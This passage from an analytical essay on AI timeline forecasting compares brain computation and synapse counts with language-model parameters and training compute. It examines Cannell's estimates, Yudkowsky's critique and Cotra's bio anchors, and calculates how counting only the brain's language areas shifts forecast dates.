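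PaLM may also be the wrong model to put in the table, because language models are trained on far more text than anyone could read. *Hostages* (2026) estimates that the largest networks are trained on about 10¹³ words or tokens, while a person meets 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood. A model that needed to store only as much knowledge as one person has might be much smaller. With the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, Millidge's figures give 3,200 to 5,600 synapses per parameter, almost exactly the same as for sight.

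This would keep the exchange rate constant, but it would also mean that language models overtook the brain's language areas in 2019. Millidge considered whether GPT-2 was already at human level and, having used such models, thought it very unlikely. The grammar tests in the previous section make the idea a little more plausible for formal competence alone, but a small GPT-2 is clearly worse than a person at anything beyond that.

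Models of 2025 and 2026 are even harder to match to the brain at a fixed number of parameters per synapse. *Hostages* puts the largest current networks at 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters, so they are not much bigger than PaLM, if at all. The figure is rough because developers of the leading closed models rarely publish their sizes. Yet these models prove theorems and finish long software projects, which PaLM couldn't do. Kimi K2 uses about a seventeenth as many parameters per token as PaLM did. Many current models also handle images. At one parameter per synapse, a system that covered language, sight and hearing would need 4 to 7 trillion parameters, several times the size of the largest networks in *Hostages*.

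Millidge's match between PaLM and the language areas was probably at least partly a coincidence. The number of parameters a model needs for a given task depends heavily on how developers design and train it, and that number has fallen while the brain has stayed the same.

### Counting the computation spent on learning

In 2022, Jacob Cannell, a forecaster who expected AGI soon, compared brains with models by the total computation used in learning, which he argued mainly determines a system's abilities. For a model, this is the FLOP used in training, and for a brain, it is the number of operations per second multiplied by the time it takes to grow up.

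| System | Operations spent on learning |
|---|---|
| Owl monkey's visual cortex | 10²¹ |
| CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text | 10²¹ |
| GPT-3, a language model from 2020 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla, a language model from 2022 | 6 × 10²³ |
| Human language areas | 10²⁴ |
| Whole human brain | 10²⁵ |

These were his own estimates. He concluded that the best language models were approaching the human language areas but still lacked long-term memory and general reasoning, because those depend on other parts of the brain. From the trend in training computation, he expected human-level language or vision around 2024, give or take three years, and estimated a 75% chance of AGI by 2032.

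This measure is better than counting parameters because a parameter that a program uses a thousand times counts a thousand times, which removes much of the distortion from copying. It is also still useful if the choice of tissue is somewhat wrong. Cannell assumed that the language areas are 10% of the brain. If they are 2.3% to 3.5%, their total would be 2.3 to 3.5 × 10²³, about the same as GPT-3's, which would mainly move the date of the match from a year or two after 2022 to 2020.

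The comparison still fits vision badly. In the table, CLIP has the same total as the monkey's visual cortex, and Cannell ranked CLIP's abilities somewhere between the monkey's and a person's. If the human visual cortex is also about a tenth of the brain, its total would be 10²⁴, a thousand times CLIP's. Cannell notes that sorting images into categories seems to involve only about a tenth of the neurons used for vision, but counting only those neurons still leaves the human total 100 times CLIP's.

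The estimate for the whole brain is also uncertain. Cannell estimates that synapses carry about 10¹⁴ signals per second, but counts this as about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, reasoning that a computer would waste many operations on idle connections. Without that hundredfold adjustment, the whole brain would have used 10²³ operations for learning by age 30, a third as many as GPT-3 used in training. Since GPT-3 was less capable than a person, either the adjustment is about right or models and brains get very different results from the same amount of computation.

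Cannell's forecast has held up well. Models became fluent roughly when he predicted, and by 2026 they could do much of the reasoning that earlier models couldn't. But this doesn't confirm every step of his argument, because the growth of computing would have made models better over those years whichever part of the brain he had used for comparison.

### Do brains and machines run different algorithms?

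In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with Moravec and later forecasters, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that all of these comparisons have the same flaw, because brains and models turn resources into abilities in different ways. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI needs about 20 watts, or that it will arrive once we can supply a computer with that much power, because we know that brains and computers use energy differently. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we don't understand how either of them turns it into thought.

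Energy comparisons make some sense once we know what each system accomplishes. *More than MACs* (2025) criticises the usual contrast between a chip's hundreds of watts and the brain's 20 for ignoring how much work each does. If a chip used 700 watts while writing for 100 people at speaking speed, it would use 7 watts per person, less than a brain. But researchers could make that comparison only after building machines that write. Yudkowsky's point is that in 1950, the figure of 20 watts wouldn't have helped anyone guess when such machines would exist.

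He thinks the amount of computation AGI needs depends on how much people know about building it. As that knowledge improves, AGI needs less computation, until the growing supply of hardware is enough. Predicting when that will happen requires knowing how fast knowledge grows and how much computation AGI needs at each level of knowledge, and counting synapses provides neither. Kimi K2 uses fewer parameters per token than PaLM but is more capable, which is the kind of change he describes.

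In the dialogue, the imaginary Moravec replies that the brain must be some evidence. Evolution produced general intelligence with about that much computation and no foresight, so engineers with the same amount shouldn't find it too hard. Yudkowsky answers that by this logic the supercomputers of the day should already have matched the vision and agility of a spider. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects intelligence to appear as soon as the hardware does, but it is weaker against someone who, like the imaginary Moravec, treats the estimate of the brain's computation as accurate to within a factor of a thousand.

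Yudkowsky rejects using the brain to predict when AGI will arrive, but he is confident that someone who really understood the problem could build a human-level mind with less computation than the brain uses. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things at once, while a chip can do a billion steps a second, one after another. A fast machine that works in sequence can imitate a slow one that works in parallel, but the reverse isn't generally true. If he is right, the brain's total computation is an upper limit on what is needed to run AGI.

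Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument in 2021. It assumes that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm quite unlike today's neural networks, and that people will one day work it out. If so, the rules that relate a neural network's size and training to its performance can't be used to estimate how much computation the brain's algorithm needs, and the brain's own figures would be a better guide. Running 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the 30 years it takes to reach adulthood comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have cost around $10 million in 2019. On this view, computers are already powerful enough, but we lack the algorithm.

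Byrnes also thinks a program that used the algorithm directly would need less computation than the brain does. For example, some circuits of neurons exist to produce a steady rhythm. Simulating one might require tracking 30 neurons and all their connections, but a programmer could get the same rhythm from one line of code that calculates a sine wave. So his argument counts against comparing brains with present-day networks, but it uses the whole brain to estimate what a brain-like program would need. He says he doesn't fully believe his assumptions, and a commenter on his post objected that the argument depends mostly on them. One assumption is that somebody will discover the brain's algorithm before ordinary neural networks reach the same abilities.

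There is good evidence that brains and AI models use different algorithms. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) points out that signals in most current AI flow mainly in one direction, while the brain has at least as many connections running from higher sensory areas back to lower ones as running forward. The brain also begins life with useful structure provided by evolution, such as edge detectors in the visual cortex. People learn to talk from perhaps a ten-thousandth of the words a large model needs, or less, which is further evidence of a difference.

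Brains and models also have similarities. Image-recognition networks develop edge detectors in their first layers, much like those in the primary visual cortex. Carlsmith describes studies in which such networks predicted about half of the explainable variation in the firing of neurons in several visual areas of monkeys' brains. One possible reason is that there are only a few efficient ways to recognise objects, and both evolution and training tend to produce them. If that were true of thinking in general, the resources of brains and models would be more comparable than Yudkowsky allows. But two systems can detect the same features with very different resources, as the table for sight shows.

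Events since 2021 partly support each side. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) looks back at Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which used several biological quantities to estimate how much training AGI would take. Yudkowsky had expected some new approach to make such calculations irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten finds that none had by 2026, and that progress came mostly from more computation and steady, measurable improvements in how developers used it. The forecast went wrong mainly because those improvements came much faster than Cotra assumed. So Yudkowsky was right that the growth of knowledge mattered more than the figure for the brain, but forecasters were able to measure that growth.

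Forecasters can also leave biology out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the Direct Approach, a method from the research group Epoch AI. It uses the measured relationship between a neural network's training and its performance to calculate an upper limit on the training that transformative AI would need. Forecasters who use this method don't have to convert synapses to parameters or decide which brain tissue to count, but they still have to decide how good a network's predictions must be before it can do people's work. Similarly, forecasters who use the brain have to decide which human abilities the model must match before they choose which tissue to count.

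## How much uncertainty the choice adds to a forecast

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast is the best-known attempt to predict the date of transformative AI from an estimate of the brain's computing power. Cotra counted the whole brain, so we can use her method to test how much the date would change if we counted only part of it.

### From a brain to a date

Cotra was working at Open Philanthropy, which had also published Carlsmith's report. In her *Draft report on AI timelines*, she tried to estimate when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She posted the draft online with a warning that its numbers were "very much in flux" and a request not to spread its main graphs.

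According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, the method estimates how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, and how much a developer could afford in each later year as chips get cheaper, budgets grow and better algorithms do more with each operation. The forecast date is the year when the second amount reaches the first.

Cotra answered the first question in several ways. The simplest was the lifetime anchor, the computation a brain does between birth and age 32. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s it comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure Byrnes used. Epoch AI's summary starts from about 10²⁷ instead. That would need a brain running at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ten times the top of Carlsmith's range, so the figure presumably allows for machines learning less efficiently than children. Cotra still thought it too low, because engineered things usually work less efficiently than their natural counterparts,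 and because it implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of the one for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, would be enough. She settled on 10²⁸ FLOP.

Cotra gave most of the weight to the three neural network anchors, which start from the computation needed to run a model. She used the "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. For text, that much data is three or four words. To allow for inefficient design, she assumed that the model would need ten times the brain's computation per subjective second, as Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI*. The total then depends on how many subjective seconds of training the model needs.

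That number rises with the model's parameter count, because a bigger model needs more examples, and with the length of each example, which Cotra called the effective horizon length. This is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Judging the next sentence of an essay takes seconds, but finding out whether a research plan was any good may take months. Nobody knew which kind of example transformative AI would need, so she used three ranges of lengths.

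| Anchor | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome (as many parameters as the human genome has bytes) | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution (all nervous systems since the first neurons) | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

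The remaining 10% covered the chance that all of these were far too low. Together they implied a probability of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra named 2050 as her median.

### How the forecast has fared

That median now looks too late. By 2022 Cotra had moved it to 2040, and Astral Codex Ten puts the range of current opinion on AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The strange anchors had little effect on the forecast because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Keeping only the middle neural network anchor gives almost the same result.

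The forecast's error came mainly from its growth rates, especially the one for algorithms. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving, every two to three years, because she expected progress to be harder on a transformative task than on a narrow benchmark. Researchers later found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where the easy gains haven't yet been used up. In a 2025 comparison reported by Astral Codex Ten, John Crox put the improvement at 3.0 times a year, against roughly 1.3 in Cotra's forecast.

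GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and the middle anchor is 11.5 orders of magnitude above that. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computation (the training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency, as Epoch AI defines it) would grow about 3.6 times a year, which would close the gap in 21 years. At the 10.7 times a year that Crox found, the gap would close in 11 years, so the mistake about growth changes the result by about ten years. Cotra's own date was later than this calculation suggests because she expected growth to slow down.

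Some later forecasts kept the brain anchors. Tom Davidson's 2023 model took its training requirement from Cotra's method and added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which brought the date to around 2040. With updated growth rates, the model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's GATE model, which uses the same kind of anchor, gives 2034 with its median settings.

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) drops comparisons with the brain because its developers think that test results are now better evidence. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a coding task AI can complete. The developers extrapolate this trend to estimate how much effective computation full automation of coding will take. In February 2026 a METR researcher published a simpler version with eight parameters, which predicts 99% automation of AI research in about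 2032, according to METR's *Notes*.

The developers of the AI Futures model still say brain-based forecasting has a surprisingly good record. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who both used it around 2000, predicted AGI in the late 2020s, which is close to many current forecasts. Moravec's record is less impressive. In 1988 he predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

### Turning a share of the brain into years

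If a forecaster counts 3.5% of the brain instead of all of it, the estimate falls by a factor of 29, or 1.46 orders of magnitude. Counting 40%, which suits a model whose tasks also include reasoning and understanding people, lowers it by a factor of 2.5, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. To convert these reductions into years, we divide the orders of magnitude by the number that effective computation gains each year.

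In the latest published figures, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), training computation for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Multiplying the annual rate by Crox's 3.0 for algorithms gives 15-fold growth a year. Crox's own total of 10.7 is lower because it uses a rate of 3.6 for computation.

| Share of the brain counted | Orders of magnitude below the whole brain | Years at 3.6× a year (Cotra's assumption) | Years at 10.7× a year | Years at 15× a year |
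|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 1.64 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 3.5% | 1.46 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 7% | 1.15 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Even the most extreme choice moves the forecast date by less than three years, and by about a year and a half at recent rates. For a model with broad abilities, it moves the date by four or five months.

These figures hold for the lifetime anchor, where the size of the tissue enters the calculation once. It enters twice in the neural network anchors, because less tissue means both less computation per subjective second and fewer parameters, and so fewer examples to train on. If the number of examples grows in proportion to the parameters, the factor of 29 applies twice and becomes about 820, or 2.9 orders of magnitude. That equals 2.5 years of growth at 15 times a year, or 5.2 years at Cotra's rate. If examples grow more slowly than parameters,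 the factor lies between 29 and 820.

The growth rates could change. Epoch AI estimates that developers have made training runs about 1.4 times longer each year, but that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, a limit developers may reach around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in computation would fall from 5 to about 3.6 times a year, which again gives Crox's total.

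Other evidence suggests that progress has sped up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the training that turns it into an assistant. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did between 2022 and then. (Cotra now works at METR.) A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks more efficient use of computation is a very large part of the wider acceleration in AI research.

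The jump may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of improvements at once. If so, the steep stretch would reflect one company catching up. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

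Nobody has converted the faster fall in loss into a growth rate for effective computation. If the rate rose to 100 times a year, counting 3.5% of the brain instead of all of it would move the forecast date by only nine months.

### Compared with everything else that is uncertain

The choice of tissue adds 0.4 to 1.5 orders of magnitude of uncertainty to a forecast, which makes it one of the smaller sources. Carlsmith's range for the whole brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, covers four orders of magnitude. The central estimates of the neural network anchors alone cover five, from 10³² to 10³⁷. Cotra considered the horizon length, which could be anywhere from one second to a billion seconds, the largest source of uncertainty in her report. Her allowance for inefficient design is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude.

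To combine independent uncertainties, we square their standard deviations, add the squares and take the square root. The total is less than the sum of the standard deviations because a high guess about one quantity often goes with a low guess about another. Suppose the choice of tissue has a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude and everything else in the forecast has one of 1.5. The total is √(1.5² + 0.5²) = √2.5, or about 1.58. Leaving out the choice of tissue would understate the forecast's standard deviation by only about 5%.

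The 0.5 is reasonable if the right share could lie anywhere between 3.5% and 100%. Spreading the probability evenly over that range on a log scale gives a standard deviation of 0.42. Putting half the probability on each end gives 0.73, and the total becomes 1.67. If the tissue enters the calculation twice, the even spread gives 0.84 and a total of 1.72. None of these changes the forecast much.

This applies only to a forecaster who is unsure which tissue to count and spreads the probability accordingly. A forecaster who settles on one end of the range shifts the whole distribution. For example, an amount of computation one standard deviation (1.5 orders of magnitude) below the median estimate of what is needed has a 16% chance of being enough. If the forecaster now counts 3.5% of the brain, the median falls by 1.46 orders of magnitude and the chance rises to 49%. Counting 40% would raise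 it only to 23%. So the choice can be a small part of the uncertainty and still make a large difference to the probability of early arrival, which is often what matters to people planning for it.

### When the choice decides the answer

The choice between the language network and the whole of the brain's grey matter changes the estimate of brain size by about 1.5 orders of magnitude. That made little difference to a forecast of growth over 11.5 orders of magnitude, but it matters much more when comparing a particular model with the brain. At one parameter per synapse, Kimi K2 is 30% of the size of the average language network and 0.9% of the size of the brain's grey matter, so it seems to be approaching human size by the first measure but is still far from it by the second.

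The same was true of earlier models. In 2021 Karnofsky reported Cotra's estimate that GPT-3 was a little smaller than a mouse's brain and would have to grow by 100 to 1,000 times to match a human's. To match 3.5% of a human brain, it would have to grow by only 3.5 to 35 times.

The lifetime anchor falls between the two kinds of case, because training runs have now reached about that size. The largest known run in Epoch AI's July 2026 count was for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table divides Grok 4's total by each version of the anchor, so a value above 1 means the run exceeded it.

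| Lifetime anchor for the whole brain | Counting the whole brain | Counting 40% | Counting 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32 years) | 500 | 1,250 | 14,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (Epoch AI's starting figure) | 0.5 | 1.25 | 14 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP (Cotra's adjusted figure) | 0.05 | 0.125 | 1.4 |

Developers passed the plain version long ago, whichever tissue we count. PaLM's training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, and PaLM didn't transform the world, so Cotra was right to think that 10²⁴ was too low. Whether developers have passed the two larger versions depends on the tissue. Grok 4 does far more than write fluent sentences, so the 3.5% column is the wrong one for it, and the fairest comparison is probably 40% or more. By that comparison, Grok 4 has barely passed Epoch AI's figure and is well short of Cotra's.

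But Cotra's figures assume the methods of 2020, and she meant them to be compared with effective computation. Five years of algorithmic progress at 3.0 times a year multiplies effective computation by about 240, which would make Grok 4's training run equivalent to 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020. That is 12 times Cotra's lifetime anchor for the whole brain. A forecaster who accepts that rate of progress can therefore say that training runs have passed the lifetime anchor, whichever brain tissue is counted. The shortest neural network anchor is still about 800 times larger than Grok 4's adjusted figure.

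The choice of tissue matters more as models get closer to an anchor. The middle neural network anchor is 5.4 orders of magnitude away from Grok 4's effective total, so the 1.46 orders between the whole brain and the language network are now 27% of the remaining distance, up from 13% in 2020.

### One share, two opposite effects

Assuming a smaller language network lowers the estimate of what a model needs to match human language, but it raises any whole-brain estimate that starts from a language model, as Drexler's did.

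The table shows both calculations. The middle column starts from the plain lifetime anchor, 10²⁴ FLOP for the whole brain. The last column starts from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP of training, assuming for the sake of argument that this was just enough to match human language.

| Share of the brain that does language | Training that language needs, if the whole brain needs 10²⁴ FLOP | Training that the whole brain needs, if GPT-3 matches language |
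|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3.5% | 3.5 × 10²² | 8.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 10% | 10²³ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 40% | 4 × 10²³ | 7.5 × 10²³ |

Changing Cannell's 10% to 3.5% therefore moves the date for human-level language earlier and makes a scaled-up estimate for the whole brain nearly three times larger. With growth of 15 times a year, each correction shifts the forecast by about five months. If language uses much of the brain, as Aliko and colleagues think, both corrections should go the other way.

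A small language network makes AGI look nearer only if the forecaster treats language as most of what AGI needs. The evidence from aphasia is against that assumption.

Forecasters also don't need the share when they have direct evidence about the target. For example, if we want to know how much training human-level language takes, and we already have a model that writes as well as people do, we can use that model's training total. The share matters only when a forecaster has a figure for language and wants one for the whole brain, or the reverse.

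The last column also gives a reason to distrust scaling up. Training Grok 4 took 38 times as much computation as the column's largest figure, and Grok 4 still couldn't do all the intellectual work that people do. Applying the factor of 29 twice, to allow for more examples as well as a larger model, raises the whole-brain figure for a 3.5% share to 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is only half of Grok 4's total. Either GPT-3 hadn't matched human language, or a cubic centimetre of the brain's reasoning areas takes more computation to reproduce than a cubic centimetre of its language areas.
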